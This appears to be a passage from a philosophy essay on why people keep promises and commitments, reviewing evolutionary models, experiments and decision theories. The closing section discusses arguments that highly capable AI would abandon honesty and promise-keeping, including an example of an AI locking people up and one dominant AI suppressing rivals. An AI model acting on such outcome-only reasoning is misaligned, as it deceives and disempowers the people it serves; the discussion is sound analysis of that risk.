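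Akdeniz and van Veelen object that people are good at judging whether an interaction is likely to be repeated. In laboratory games, people cooperate more when the experimenter sets a higher chance of another round. But the simulated agents also responded to clues, and some did best by cooperating when another meeting was improbable, so the objection is not decisive. Still, the theory requires people's estimate of that probability to stay fairly high. If it fell to one in a thousand, cooperation would be the better choice in the example above only if repeated games lasted about 500 rounds.

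Another objection is that a cautious player could defect in the first round and begin cooperating only if there is a second. Against a partner who forgives a single defection, this earns 3 instead of 2 in a one-shot game and 21 instead of 20 over ten rounds. The simulated agents had to either reciprocate from the start or defect throughout, so they could not use this strategy. Zefferman (2013) added other strategies to the model in *Direct Reciprocity Under Uncertainty Does Not Explain One-Shot Cooperation* and found that one-shot cooperation could almost disappear. Zimmermann and Efferson likewise criticise the assumption that people cannot adjust when they learn more about how long a relationship will last.

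Delton and Krasnow replied that Zefferman had chosen strategies against which defecting first was best even in a long relationship. Mistaking such a relationship for a single meeting loses nothing, so their own model also predicts defection there. They had assumed that reciprocity already existed and asked what uncertainty would add. This is a fair defence of the model, but the theory still depends on cooperation having been the best first move in the ancestral world. The interactions that mattered may also have been repeated too rarely. Akdeniz and van Veelen point out that neighbours who meet daily may have only a few chances in a lifetime to save or betray one another.

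Vanberg's experiment on promises helps to separate the two accounts. Participants were equally likely to meet any of their anonymous partners again, yet they kept their own promises more often than promises someone else had made to their new partner. A theory based on the chance of meeting again does not predict this difference unless it adds that breaking one's own promise does more damage if discovered.

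People also help friends who will never be able to repay them, and explain that the friend would have done the same. Akdeniz and van Veelen use a simple game to show how a commitment to do this could benefit both friends. Each friend has either 3 or nothing, and a lucky friend can share with an unlucky one so that both have 2. If each is lucky half the time, committed friends average 1.75, compared with 1.5 for friends who never share. The Maasai have a relationship called *osotua*, in which partners give only when the other is in need, even if most of the gifts go one way. A commitment to help in need directly predicts such one-sided giving, whereas reciprocity theorists can explain it as a misfire of a habit of exchange.

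### Relatives and rival groups

Selection can favour helping relatives because they are likely to carry the same genes. Under Hamilton's rule, named after the biologist W. D. Hamilton, it favours an act when

*rb* > *c*

where *c* is what the helper loses, *b* is what the recipient gains, and *r* is how closely the two are related. For full siblings *r* is one half, so selection favours helping a sister if she gains more than twice what the helper loses. If early humans lived mostly among kin, they could have evolved a general kindness towards neighbours that their descendants now extend to strangers.

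Living among kin is not enough for kindness to evolve, because relatives who live close together also compete. A neighbour's additional children may take the places of other children who carry the same genes, which can cancel the benefit of helping her. Kindness evolves only if people cooperate with closer relatives than the ones they compete with.

Even where kin selection works, it predicts the wrong behaviour in the ultimatum game. A responder who rejects 1 euro out of 4 loses 1 euro and makes the proposer lose 3, so *b* is −3. The rule favours rejection only if *r* is below minus one third, meaning the proposer is much less related to her than an average member of the population. Relatedness also doesn't depend on who has more money, so if it made her spiteful towards a proposer who had more than she did, it should make her spiteful towards the same person when he had less. But people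 who reject low offers are not spiteful in general, and many give money away when they are ahead.

Kin selection could make a rich person generous to a poor relative, since the same sum is worth more to someone who has little. But it gives no reason to destroy money to hurt someone who has more. It also doesn't explain why a person's generosity depends on what the other person did. In an experiment by James Cox that Akdeniz and van Veelen describe, trustees returned more money to trustors who had chosen to send it than to partners who had played no part in providing it.

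Cultural group selection is a better candidate. Groups whose customs help them prosper may displace other groups or be imitated by them. Because newcomers and children adopt local customs, groups can differ much more in behaviour than in genes, so selection between groups can act more strongly on customs than on genes. Competition between groups can also give people a strong incentive to cooperate. *Between-group competition and human cooperation* reports that, in the laboratory, such competition greatly increased contributions to a common fund and raised average earnings, even though the groups changed every round.

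Efferson, Bernhard and colleagues (2024), in *Super-additive cooperation*, modelled repeated dealings and group competition separately and together. Repeated dealings alone failed to sustain cooperation once the model allowed ambiguous reciprocity, their term for giving more than one received from a stingy partner and less than one received from a generous one. Such strategies spread among cooperators and then gave way to strategies that always returned less than they received. Raising the number of rounds from 100 to 1,000 made almost no difference, which is a further problem for the theory that cooperation is a mistake that does little harm to the person making it.

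Group competition usually failed alone too, because groups quickly became alike. Together, the two could sustain cooperation, since competition between groups limited the ambiguous strategies. People then evolved to reciprocate generously within their own group and ungenerously outside it. Efferson and colleagues found the same pattern in a one-shot game in Papua New Guinea. The strategies in their model depended on a partner's group and last transfer, not on any sign of character. The model therefore shows that two rival explanations depend on each other, but it does not test them against commitment.

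Rejected offers are harder to explain as a custom that benefits the group. Although a norm of equality might benefit the group by moving resources to people who need them more, Akdeniz and van Veelen describe an ultimatum game in which players moved chips towards the player who gained less from them. Each chip was worth three times as much to one player as to the other, so a norm that served the group would have moved chips the other way.

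The two accounts also differ on who benefits. If rejection enforces a group norm, it benefits the proposer's later partners, whereas a commitment to reject benefits the responder herself. An experiment could distinguish the accounts by comparing what rejecters earn, when proposers can identify them, with what accepters in the same group earn.

### Choosing a side in a quarrel

In *A Solution to the Mysteries of Morality* (2013), the psychologists Peter DeScioli and Robert Kurzban consider the bystanders to a dispute. Suppose ten people watch two others quarrel, and everyone who joins a side loses one point for each bystander on the other side. If they back their own friends and divide evenly, each loses five points. If they all side against whoever broke a recognised rule, none of them loses anything, and anyone who instead supported a friend who broke the rule would face nine opponents.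 Each bystander therefore does best to side against the rule-breaker when the others do, even if the rule is pointless.

Backing the stronger party would also bring everyone to the same side, but it would let stronger members bully the rest of the group. Moral rules avoid this because either party may be the offender. As Capraro and colleagues summarise the theory, people have a mental list of wrongs that differ in seriousness, and they side against whoever has committed the most serious one. They also try to change the list to suit themselves. Rules that nearly everyone would want, such as the ban on killing, become common, while others vary with the interests of those who promote them.

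This theory explains why moral judgment often follows rules about acts rather than results, which the commitment account explains poorly. Bystanders can often agree that a man pushed someone off a bridge, but they may never agree on how many people would otherwise have died, so rules about acts are better signals for choosing a side. The theory also suggests why people might trust those who share their answer to a sacrificial dilemma, as Bostyn, Chandrashekar and Roets found. Someone who considers the same acts wrong will probably take the same side in a quarrel.

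The side-taking theory explains private conscience less well. In *Moral Psychology as Accountability*, Dill and Darwall adopt DeScioli and Kurzban's distinction between conscience, which governs a person's own conduct, and condemnation, which responds to the conduct of others. In this theory, the main benefit of conscience is that it keeps its owner from being condemned. But many trustees kept their promises when nobody could have identified a breach. A defender would have to borrow the argument about mistakes with minor consequences and say that people often misjudge what others will discover.

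Dill and Darwall also argue that people who condemn a wrongdoer want him to hold himself accountable by accepting the standard he broke and following it in future. If condemnation only showed which side someone was on, the wrongdoer's remorse should matter little. Under the commitment account, his remorse would matter because people are deciding whether to rely on him again.

An experimenter could separate the theories by studying dealings between two people with no chance that anyone else will hear of them. People have little reason to care about rules in such dealings if the rules serve side-taking, but the most reason if they serve commitment, because nothing else protects the person who has to trust.

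### Fair shares in a market for partners

In *A Mutualistic Approach to Morality* (2013), Nicolas Baumard, Jean-Baptiste André and Dan Sperber explain fairness by partner choice. People lose their partners to others if they demand too much and are exploited if they accept too little. Competition for partners therefore favours a sense of fairness, which people use to judge what each side is due.

A small example shows why fair shares may be close to equal. Two people hunt together for game worth 10, and one of them proposes how to divide it. If the other leaves, she loses 1 searching for a new partner, with whom she is equally likely to propose or respond. Whatever the usual division is, she can expect an average of 5 across the two roles, so leaving is worth 4 and she should accept nothing less. If she would lose only 0.1 by searching, she should hold out for 4.9. This argument supplies the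 further assumption that the commitment account needed to explain why people so often set their minimum near one half.

The responder in this example gains by walking away, but a responder in a laboratory has no one else to go to. The mutualist theory therefore needs the further assumption that a sense of fairness formed in such markets persists outside them. The theory predicts flexible judgments, since what someone is due depends on her contribution and her other options. It doesn't specifically explain why people would keep a promise after circumstances have made its terms unfair, or refuse to look at the size of a temptation.

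Burdensome promises would therefore be a good test. If a trustee promises to return 5 of the 6 euros and then learns that the trustor had expected only 3, he could arguably return less and still be fair, but he would have to return the 5 to keep his word. Otherwise the theories overlap, because being chosen as a partner is one way a person can benefit from a visible commitment. They differ mainly over whether people choosing a partner look for someone with a good sense of proportion or someone who will keep a promise without reconsidering it.

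### Customs, habits and other societies

People may have no special adaptation for keeping commitments. Children learn that lying gets them into trouble and that people who share are popular, and adults may carry the resulting habits into a laboratory. Zefferman goes further and proposes that people evolved to learn whatever norms prevail around them. The folk theorem in game theory supports his proposal, because it shows that almost any pattern of behaviour can last if players meet often enough and stop cooperating with anyone who departs from it. Since different groups will settle into different patterns, a newcomer does better to learn the local rules than to cooperate automatically.

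Variation between societies is the best evidence for this view. In *"Economic Man" in Cross-Cultural Perspective* (2005), Joseph Henrich and colleagues compared 15 small-scale societies. Machiguenga proposers in the Peruvian Amazon offered about a quarter of the money on average, and responders almost never refused. Whale hunters in Lamalera, Indonesia, who depend on large crews, offered more than half. Among the Au and Gnau of Papua New Guinea, some responders rejected offers of more than half, apparently because accepting a large gift creates a debt.

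An inborn capacity for anger could explain these results if people get angry when they receive less than they have learned to expect. A universal, inborn demand for half of the money cannot. The Machiguenga have little experience of sharing with strangers, so they would have little reason to be angry at a small gift from one. If culture sets these expectations, the commitment account still explains why refusing at a loss can be worthwhile, but we also need to know the local custom to predict which offers people will reject.

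If cooperation were only a habit, it should fade as people gain experience of settings that don't reward it. If people learned it by copying successful neighbours, they should drop it once they understood that it left them worse off. Akdeniz and van Veelen stress that responders know they are giving up money when they reject an offer, and do it to get even. This is evidence against simple copying, but weaker evidence against a norm that people have come to value for its own sake.

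### What chimpanzees do

Akdeniz and van Veelen argue that kinship and repeated interaction alone cannot explain why human morality is so much more elaborate than that of other apes, since relatedness within groups of hunter-gatherers is similar to that within groups of chimpanzees or gorillas. Chimpanzees also recognise one another and deal with the same companions for years.

In 2007, Keith Jensen, Josep Call and Michael Tomasello tested chimpanzees in a version of the ultimatum game. One animal chose between two ways of dividing ten raisins, and the other could accept by pulling a rod. Responders took almost any offer that gave them something, including two raisins when the proposer could have offered five. They behaved much like players who care only about material payoffs.

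Darby Proctor and colleagues reached a different conclusion in 2013. Their chimpanzees chose between tokens that stood for equal and unequal divisions of food, and picked the equal one more often when a partner had to hand the token back before either could eat. Critics replied that no partner ever refused, so the proposers had no reason to fear refusal and the game did not test whether chimpanzees reject unfair offers. Both experiments suggest that chimpanzees rarely give up food to resist a bad division. Researchers still dispute whether chimpanzees make fairer offers when they need a partner's consent.

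Akdeniz and van Veelen attribute the difference to how humans make a living. People plan together, divide work and make agreements that take time to pay off, which creates opportunities to cheat. They can also make promises and imagine how someone else will react, and a commitment to reject low offers works only if proposers can foresee the rejection. But if Proctor and colleagues are right, chimpanzee proposers have some of this foresight, so a lack of it does not explain why chimpanzee responders fail to reject low offers.

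Like the commitment theory, theories of learned norms and cultural group selection predict a gap between humans and other animals, because language and cumulative culture also distinguish humans. Defenders of reciprocity can argue that other animals lack the memory or self-control that delayed exchange requires. The comparison between species therefore counts mainly against explanations that rely only on kinship or repeated interaction.

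### Rivals or parts of one explanation?

Nearly all of these theories can explain cooperation with anonymous strangers, so demonstrating it again will not help to choose between them. Favouring one's own group fits cultural group selection, reciprocity in which people treat shared membership as a sign that they will meet again, and loyalty to likely partners. Punishment may be a form of bargaining, a way of publicly taking sides, or evidence of the punisher's character.

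Some of the theories also explain different things. Side-taking could explain why people classify acts as wrong, the market for partners what counts as a fair share, and culture how these standards vary from place to place. Commitment would then explain why people keep to the standards even when they lose by it. But the theories conflict over why people do this. If people keep their word to strangers only because they cannot rule out meeting them again, or because groups with such customs prospered, then a reputation for doing so need never have benefited the individual.

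Critics may say that the commitment account was fitted to behaviour already known, and that it is flexible enough to cover generosity, revenge and extortion. This criticism partly applies to Akdeniz and van Veelen, who infer commitment from known behaviour. But Hirshleifer predicted in 1987, before the evidence came in, that useful anger and gratitude should depend on what the other party has just done. Later experiments with computer-generated offers and forced choices largely supported this. The result was a success for the theory, although any theory based on reciprocity would predict something similar.

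Jordan, Hoffman and colleagues predicted more specifically that punishing offenders would lose most of its value as a signal when people could help victims instead, and their experiment confirmed this. Other predictions have had little support, including that people calculate less in order to win trust and that people who refuse to open the trapdoor return more money. The evidence is mixed on Frank's prediction that people can recognise cooperators.

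Unlike the rival explanations, the commitment account requires that people who are bound to keep their word earn more than cheats in one-shot dealings because others recognise them as trustworthy. In Fehr and Fischbacher's experiment, however, the selfish players earned more.

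## Whether better reasoning dissolves the commitments

A disposition to keep promises has to survive its owner's reflection as well as competition from cheats. Once the trustor has sent her 3 euros, the trustee has nothing more to gain from his promise. Returning 4 euros will only leave him 4 euros poorer, and this seems more obvious the more clearly he thinks.

Thomas Hobbes gave this reasoning to a character in *Leviathan* (1651) called the Foole. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Game Theory and Ethics* (2021) explains, the Foole thinks it can be reasonable to break an agreement that the other party has already kept. Suppose Claudia and Laura have exchanged promises. If both keep their promises, each gets 2, and if neither does, each gets 1. If only one breaks her promise, she gets 3 and the other gets 0. If Claudia keeps hers first, Laura can get 2 by keeping hers or 3 by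 breaking it, so the Foole would advise her to break it. If Claudia foresees this, she has reason not to keep her own promise, however honest she is, and both end with 1.

As in the trust game, if Laura would feel guilty enough about cheating, keeping her word would be her best option. Careful thought would confirm this, because the consequences she has to weigh include how she will feel afterwards. Reasoning therefore doesn't undermine a commitment enforced by feeling, as long as the feeling lasts. This leaves open whether a person without such feelings could have a reason to keep her word, and whether the feelings would last in someone who understood where they came from.

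### Acting on a disposition it was rational to acquire

David Gauthier tried to answer the Foole without appealing to guilt. *Morals by Agreement* (1986) compares two kinds of people. A straightforward maximizer always does whatever best serves her interests. A constrained maximizer does her part in a fair and mutually beneficial arrangement if she expects the others to do theirs, and otherwise behaves like a straightforward maximizer.

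If everyone can recognise both types, constrained maximizers earn 2 with each other and 1 with anyone else, while straightforward maximizers always earn 1. Gauthier also considered what happens when people can only partly read one another. Let *r* be the share of constrained maximizers in the population. Let *p* be the chance that two of them recognise each other and cooperate, and *q* the chance that one of them mistakes a straightforward maximizer for her own kind and gets exploited. With the payoffs above, and with both players choosing at once,

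constrained maximizer's average = 1 + *rp* − (1 − *r*)*q*

straightforward maximizer's average = 1 + 2*rq*

Constraint is the better strategy when *p*/*q* > 1 + 1/*r*. The ratio *p*/*q* has to be a little more than 2 if nearly everyone is constrained, more than 3 if half the population is, and more than 11 if one person in ten is. In the 1993 experiment by Frank, Gilovich and Regan, participants expected cooperation from cooperators only about 1.5 times as often as from defectors. People who expected cooperation from defectors that often would do better as straightforward maximizers in this game.

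Sugden, in *On David Gauthier's Theories of Coordination and Cooperation*, points out that Gauthier showed constraint to be better only if people can read one another's dispositions well enough and enough other people are constrained. Gauthier gave informal reasons to think that both conditions hold in ordinary life.

Even where they do hold, the calculation shows only that it is rational to become a constrained maximizer. MacIntosh points out in *Two Gauthiers?* that Gauthier also needed a second claim, that it is rational to act on this disposition once one has acquired it. The Foole could accept the first claim and reject the second, agreeing that Laura was wise to become trustworthy but telling her that she would now be wise to cheat.

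In *Reasons and Persons* (1984), Derek Parfit rejected the further step. In one of his cases, taken from Schelling, a robber threatens to kill a man's children unless the man opens his safe. The man takes a drug that makes him temporarily irrational, so that threats no longer influence him and the robber has nothing to gain by carrying them out. Taking the drug was rational, but this doesn't make what the man does under its influence rational. Similarly, Laura could have good reason to become someone who keeps her promises without having good reason to keep this one.

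Another of Parfit's cases is harder for Gauthier. Two people share an island, and one forces the other to work for him by threatening to blow them both up. The victim frees himself by visibly becoming a person who ignores threats. One day the bully forgets this and threatens to set off the bomb unless he gets a coconut. If the victim acts on his new disposition, both will die. Acquiring that disposition was rational, but it is hard to believe that this makes it rational to die over a coconut.

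Gauthier later changed his position. In *Assure and Threaten* (1994), he argued that someone should carry out a plan only if she will do better by carrying it out than if she had never adopted it. Returning the money passes this test, because the trustee ends with 2 euros and would have had nothing if nobody had trusted him. Rejecting an offer of 1 euro after threatening to do so fails it, because the responder gets nothing and could have had 1 euro if she had never made the threat. By the same test, the man on the island should hand over the coconut.

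Under the revised test, a clear thinker keeps her promises but does not carry out threats that have failed. Others can foresee this, so they need not take her threats seriously. Reasoning by this test can therefore replace guilt in making promises credible, but it cannot replace anger in making threats credible.

### Is a faithful player still playing the same game?

The economist Ken Binmore objected that Gauthier's argument misuses game theory. He argued that payoffs represent everything that matters to a player's choice. If Laura would rather cooperate with Claudia than exploit her, her payoff for mutual cooperation must be higher than her payoff for exploitation, so a table that lists them as 2 and 3 is wrong.

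The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Game Theory* gives an example of Binmore's point, which he also made against people who think players can reason as a team. Suppose two players in a prisoner's dilemma care about how well they do together. If this raises the value of mutual cooperation from 2 to more than 3, they are playing an assurance game, in which each prefers to cooperate if the other will. If it raises the value only to 2.5, they are still in a prisoner's dilemma and will still defect, so in neither case does a rational player cooperate in a prisoner's dilemma.

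Ross and Dumouchel (2004), in *Emotions as Strategic Signals*, applied this criticism to Frank. They argued that his theory is a version of constrained maximization, and agreed with Binmore that such games make no consistent mathematical sense. But they thought Frank had noticed something real. In their view, emotions are social signals that follow cultural conventions and help people settle which game they are playing. These signals can commit people in assurance games but not in prisoner's dilemmas.

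Frank's reply, *In Defense of Sincerity Detection*, appeared in the same issue of the journal. As its title indicates, he was most concerned to protect his claim that people can tell sincere feeling from pretence. Ross and Dumouchel (2004) then answered him in *Sincerity is Just Consistency*.

I think the charge of inconsistency does little harm to Frank's argument. The payoffs in his model are material, and they determine which dispositions spread. A trustee with a strong conscience faces a dilemma if we count only euros, but not if we also count his feelings. These two descriptions are consistent, and Frank needs the first to explain how conscience survives and the second to explain what the trustee does.

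Gauthier is more vulnerable because he wanted to justify cooperation without changing what people want. Sugden defends him by redefining payoffs as what a player would prefer if she were choosing between outcomes with nobody else involved. Laura might then prefer 3 to 2 in this sense and still have a reason to cooperate with Claudia. This makes Gauthier's claim coherent, though whether it is true remains open.

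Sugden also questions whether it is always better to reason as an individual. He imagines two footballers who must instantly choose the same side for a pass. They have a 10 percent chance of scoring if both go left, 11 percent if both go right, and none if they choose different sides. Right seems the obvious choice, but a player who asks only what he should do, given what he expects of his teammate, has no decisive reason to choose it. Right is best only if his teammate also goes right, and his teammate faces the same problem. Players who ask "What should we do?" can both choose right because it gives them the best chance of scoring together.

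David Hodgson used a game of this kind in 1967 to show that people who care only about the best overall result can fail to bring it about if each reasons separately. Sugden sees constrained maximization as a related idea, in which each person does her part in the combination that everyone would have agreed on. If he is right, the Foole and the faithful partner may both reason correctly about different questions. But unlike the footballers, Laura and Claudia do not want quite the same thing, so Laura still needs a reason to ask the shared question when she would gain more by asking the other one.

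### The toxin and the hitchhiker

Two thought experiments separate the benefit of being committed to an act from the benefit of the act itself. Gregory Kavka described the first in *The Toxin Puzzle* (1983). A billionaire offers you a million dollars if, at midnight tonight, you intend to drink a toxin tomorrow afternoon. The toxin would make you painfully ill for a day but do no lasting harm. If you had the intention, he will pay you tomorrow morning, whether or not you go on to drink. You may not hire someone to force you or arrange any other incentive.

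By the afternoon, you either have the money or you don't, and drinking can only make you ill. You know this tonight, so you expect not to drink, and it is hard to see how you could sincerely intend to. Kavka concluded that people cannot intend to do something just because having the intention would benefit them, and that they also need a reason to act.

In Parfit's hitchhiker case, a driver finds a traveller stranded in the desert. The traveller promises to pay for a lift once they reach home, but he cannot lie convincingly. If he would have no reason to pay after getting home, the driver can tell and leaves him in the desert. *Functional Decision Theory*, by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares (2017), sets the fare at 1,000 dollars, treats being left to die as equivalent to losing a million, and assumes the driver can judge with 99 percent accuracy whether a traveller will pay.

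Theories of rational choice disagree about whether a traveller who has reached the city should pay the driver. Causal decision theory recommends the act with the best effects from now on. Paying cannot cause a rescue that has already happened, so on this theory the traveller should keep the money. Most drivers will therefore refuse to rescue someone who reasons this way.

But under causal decision theory, it can be rational to bind oneself in advance, as Schelling's house buyer did with his bet. A causal reasoner in the desert would take a pill that made cheating the driver feel as bad as losing 2,000 dollars. Once in the city, she would pay him because the guilt would make paying her best option.

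Resolute choice requires less preparation. On this view, someone who adopts the best available plan can have reason to carry it out because she adopted it, even if she would choose differently when starting afresh. The traveller pays in the city without a pill, but she must have resolved to do so in the desert. Edward McClennen, the best-known defender of resolute choice, also wrote about Gauthier in *Constrained Maximization and Resolute Choice* (McClennen, 2009).

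According to functional decision theory, the traveller should pay even if she had never thought about the matter before she reached the city. The theory treats a decision as the output of a procedure that may operate in more than one place. If the driver predicts accurately because her judgment tracks how the traveller decides, the same procedure determines both whether the traveller pays and what the driver expects. The traveller should therefore choose the output with the best results overall. If it is "pay", she loses 1,000 dollars in 99 cases out of 100 and a million in the other, or 10,990 on average. If it is "don't pay", she loses a million in 99 cases out of 100, or 990,000 on average.

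| Theory | What has to happen before the moment of action? | Pays the driver? | Drinks the toxin? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Causal | A change in her incentives or feelings | Only if that change makes paying best | No, since the rules forbid such a change |
| Resolute | A decision to follow the plan | Yes | Yes |
| Functional | Nothing | Yes, if the driver's judgment tracks her decision | Yes, if the billionaire's does |

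On all three theories, a clear-headed person can sometimes keep her word. They differ on whether she must first have bound herself and on what counts as binding.

One difficulty with functional decision theory is that the traveller must weigh what would have happened if her reasoning had come out differently, even though she already knows she is in the city. Yudkowsky and Soares acknowledge that nobody has a full account of how to evaluate such possibilities.

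The theory's advice also depends on readability, much as selection does. In the desert, rescue matters so much more than the fare that the traveller would have reason to pay even if the driver judged correctly only just over half the time. In the trust game, a functional reasoner would keep faith only if doing so made people more than three times as likely to trust him, the same threshold as for selection. The trustor's judgment also has to depend on how the trustee actually decides. If raters go by the trustee's gender, as those in Schniter and Shields's experiment mostly seem to have done, he has no reason of this kind to be honest.

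### Do people cooperate less when they think?

People rarely use decision theory to decide whether to keep a promise. If human decency were mainly an impulse that reasoning corrects, people should become more selfish when they have time to think.

David Rand, Joshua Greene and Martin Nowak reported evidence for this in *Spontaneous Giving and Calculated Greed* (2012). In several experiments, participants could contribute money to a fund shared by four people, though each person earned the most by contributing nothing. Those who decided quickly contributed more. In some experiments, the researchers told one group to decide within ten seconds and another to wait at least that long, and the hurried group gave more. Rand and colleagues proposed that people acquire cooperative habits in daily life, where cooperation usually benefits them, and that reflection lets them notice when it does not.

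The first comparison cannot show that speed caused generosity, since generous people may simply find the decision easier. The deadlines avoid this problem only if researchers keep participants who missed them in the analysis. Suppose half of all people decide quickly and give 80 percent of their money, the other half decide slowly and give 50 percent, and a deadline changes nobody's decision. The hurried and unhurried groups then both give 65 percent on average. If the researchers discard the people who missed the deadline, only the quick half of the hurried group remains, and it gives 80 percent, which is 15 points more than the unhurried group even though hurrying had no effect.

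In 2017, 21 laboratories repeated one of the deadline experiments under a plan they had registered in advance. About two thirds of the hurried participants took longer than the ten seconds allowed. When the laboratories included everyone, hurried participants gave 0.4 percentage points less than those who had to wait. When they included only people who obeyed the time limits, hurried participants gave 10.4 points more. In the original data, hurried participants gave 8.6 points more when everyone was included and 15.3 points more when only those who obeyed were. The new results would be expected if time pressure had no effect and the difference came from excluding people who missed the limits.

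Montealegre and Jimenez-Leal (2019), in *The role of trust in the social heuristics hypothesis*, tested whether hurrying makes people more generous among those who should have been most likely to show the effect. In Colombia, 287 participants, most of whom had never taken part in a similar study, first wrote about a time when trusting others had turned out well or badly. They then decided, some of them under time pressure, how much of 8,000 pesos to contribute to a shared fund. Remembering a good experience made people more generous, but hurrying did not. Among those who recalled a good experience, the hurried participants gave 5,350 pesos on average and the others 5,485. Among those who recalled a bad one, the hurried participants gave 4,715 and the others 4,815.

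In two experiments, one in Colombia and one online in Britain, with 1,066 participants in all, encouraging people to decide intuitively did not increase cooperation. Montealegre and Jimenez-Leal found an effect only when they excluded people who had not followed instructions. In Colombia, only 26 percent of the participants given a deadline met it, and only 56 percent of all participants answered both questions about the rules correctly. Some may therefore not have known which choice was selfish, however long they took to decide.

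Meta-analyses also disagree. In 2016 Rand combined 67 studies and found that people cooperated more when experimenters encouraged intuition, provided that defecting always paid better. Kvarven, Strømland and colleagues (2020), in *The intuitive cooperation hypothesis revisited*, combined 82 experiments with over 29,000 participants and found a much smaller effect, which could not be detected without the six experiments that had told people to rely on emotion instead of reason. Telling people to follow their feelings may suggest that they ought to be generous, so these six experiments are poor evidence about what happens when people stop to think.

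The evidence therefore does not show that a little reflection makes people selfish. It is less informative about hours of reflection or large temptations. Few of these experiments involved a promise or a partner who had already taken a risk, so they test general cooperativeness better than they test commitment.

People cooperate less as they gain experience with laboratory games. According to the encyclopedia's entry on game theory, most people who play a series of single prisoner's dilemmas with changing partners start by cooperating and gradually learn to defect. When people play repeatedly with the same partner and know which round is the last, they learn to defect earlier and earlier. The second pattern looks like the Foole's reasoning, since someone who expects defection in the last round has no reason to cooperate in the one before.

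The first pattern has a different explanation, which the entry attributes to the economist Michael Bacharach. A minority of players defect from the beginning, and the others start defecting to protect themselves. A constrained maximizer would do the same, so the decline doesn't show that anyone has reasoned their way out of a commitment. Experimenters could separate the two explanations by matching initial cooperators only with each other. Cooperation should then last if people had been defecting to protect themselves, and fade if they had been slow to see that defecting was in their interest.

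### When thinking serves only to cheat

*Intuition, deliberation, and the evolution of cooperation* (Adam Bear and David Rand, 2016) models how such habits and corrections might evolve. Agents play a prisoner's dilemma that is sometimes a single game and sometimes part of a longer relationship in which cooperation can benefit both players. An agent can follow its default response, or give up some payoff to find out which kind of game it is in and respond accordingly. The amount it must give up varies from one occasion to the next.

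Suppose cooperating lowers an agent's payoff by 1 and gives its partner 4. An agent that cooperates by default loses 1 unnecessarily in every game played only once. If half the games are like this, finding out which kind it is playing is worth 0.5 on average, so the agent should think whenever thinking lowers its payoff by less than that. If it discovers a longer relationship, it still cooperates, so thinking changes its behaviour only when defection is safe.

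Bear and Rand found that when longer relationships were rare, selection favoured agents that always defected and never stopped to think. When such relationships were common enough, it favoured agents that cooperated by default and thought only in order to defect. It never favoured agents that defected by default and used thought to cooperate.

Stephan Jagau and Matthijs van Veelen challenged this last conclusion in 2017 with a more general version of the model. They showed that selection can also favour agents that are selfish by default and cooperate after thinking, depending on assumptions such as how the cost of thinking varies.

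Suppose, for example, that thinking is effortless on half of all occasions and takes far too much effort on the rest, and that 30 percent of games belong to longer relationships. In those relationships, two cooperators get 3 each, and both get nothing if either defects. In single games, an agent loses 1 by cooperating. Everyone defects by default but cooperates after discovering that a game belongs to a longer relationship. An agent that discovers this gains by cooperating, because half the time its partner has discovered it too. When an agent cannot think, it does better to defect, because cooperating would gain it an average of 0.3 × 0.5 × 3 = 0.45 from longer relationships and lose it 0.7 × 1 = 0.7 from single games. In this population, thinking therefore only changes choices from defection to cooperation.

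Whether thought undermines or supports cooperation therefore depends on what people would have done without thinking. Both models also leave out guilt and partners' ability to see whether an agent is thinking, both of which matter to commitment. In the envelope game, partners can see an agent thinking and may leave because of it. Without guilt, nothing stops the models' agents from cheating once they know it is safe. The models describe how thought would correct decency that rests on a mistake about the future, but they don't cover someone who keeps a promise knowing that nobody will ever find out.

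### Learning where a scruple came from

Someone who reflects more deeply may ask why people have scruples at all. Suppose Laura comes to believe that her sense of obligation exists because people who had it attracted better partners. She may wonder whether promises really bind her, or only seem to because thinking so was useful to her ancestors.

Philosophers call this an evolutionary debunking argument. Dale and Saad (2024), in *Evolutionary debunking and value alignment*, explain it with an example inspired by the philosopher Richard Joyce. You believe baobab trees are native to Australia, then discover that somebody gave you a pill to make you believe it. The belief could still be true, but you no longer have a good reason to hold it. If natural selection shaped moral beliefs for their usefulness, regardless of their truth, we seem to have no good reason to hold them either.

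Some versions of the argument target all moral beliefs, while others target only some. Joshua Greene argued that deontological values have less justification than consequentialist ones. The commitment account may seem to support his view, since it explains why people would feel bound by rules whether or not the rules had any further authority.

A common reply is that the argument proves too much. Selection also shaped people's other beliefs and concerns, so anyone who debunks only some of them has to explain why the rest are exempt. This reply is especially strong against the Foole, because natural selection would certainly have favoured concern for oneself. Katarzyna de Lazari-Radek and Peter Singer argued in 2012 that evolutionary debunking undermines egoistic values but not impartial concern for everyone's welfare. If Laura discounts her sense of obligation because it evolved, she should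 also discount her conviction that her own gain matters most, which leaves her with no argument for cheating Claudia.

Another reply is constructivism, the view that moral facts depend on the values people hold. Sharon Street used the debunking argument to support it. On this view, Laura's obligation would not be an illusion, because it never depended on anything her ancestors could have failed to detect. People whose values had evolved differently would have different obligations. Dale and Saad compare this to etiquette, where nobody feels deceived on learning that the rules depend on people's attitudes.

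Even if the debunking argument succeeds and Laura stops believing that breaking a promise is really wrong, she may still feel wretched after breaking one. Guilt would then give her the same reason to keep her promises as it did at the start. Similarly, people who learn why humans so easily come to fear snakes do not usually stop fearing them. The argument is a greater threat to the commitment of someone who keeps promises only because she believes she must. If she gives up that belief and feels no guilt, she has no motive left to keep them.

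Over time, people may also change their feelings to fit their beliefs. Someone who decides that her guilt is baseless can try to reason herself out of it or practise ignoring it. But the explanation of how guilt about promises evolved can also give her a reason to keep it, unlike the explanation of a fear of harmless snakes. If others can tell that she has a conscience and trust her for it, she would be worse off without it, even by the Foole's standards. If nobody can tell, the same reasoning favours getting rid of it.

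## What the human case shows about strong optimizers

People can think carefully about a promise and still keep it. But some writers on artificial intelligence expect that an agent far more capable than any person would stop observing procedural norms, such as keeping promises and not deceiving.

They argue, roughly, that training and competition reward results and so favour agents that choose by results. Following a norm of conduct sometimes leads to a worse result. A weak agent may not notice when this happens, but a stronger one will, and it will break the norm whenever that helps. On this view, agents follow the norm less and less as they become more capable.

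### Three versions of the argument

In *Foom & Doom 2* (2025), Steven Byrnes discusses three versions of this argument. He calls a preference consequentialist if it depends on the state of the world after an action is over, especially long after. Other preferences can also depend on what happens along the way. In one of his examples, an AI that wants people to end up in control of their world could lock them up now and hand control back later, but an AI that wants people to remain in control could not.

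One version of the argument is that AIs that care only about outcomes would outcompete the others. Byrnes expects a single AI to become dominant and thinks it would need to care about outcomes only enough to get there. He compares it to a million sped-up copies of the mathematician John von Neumann, who, like all humans, did not care only about outcomes. Byrnes is confident that such an AI could prevent any rival from ever appearing. His reply is less reassuring if several AIs keep competing.

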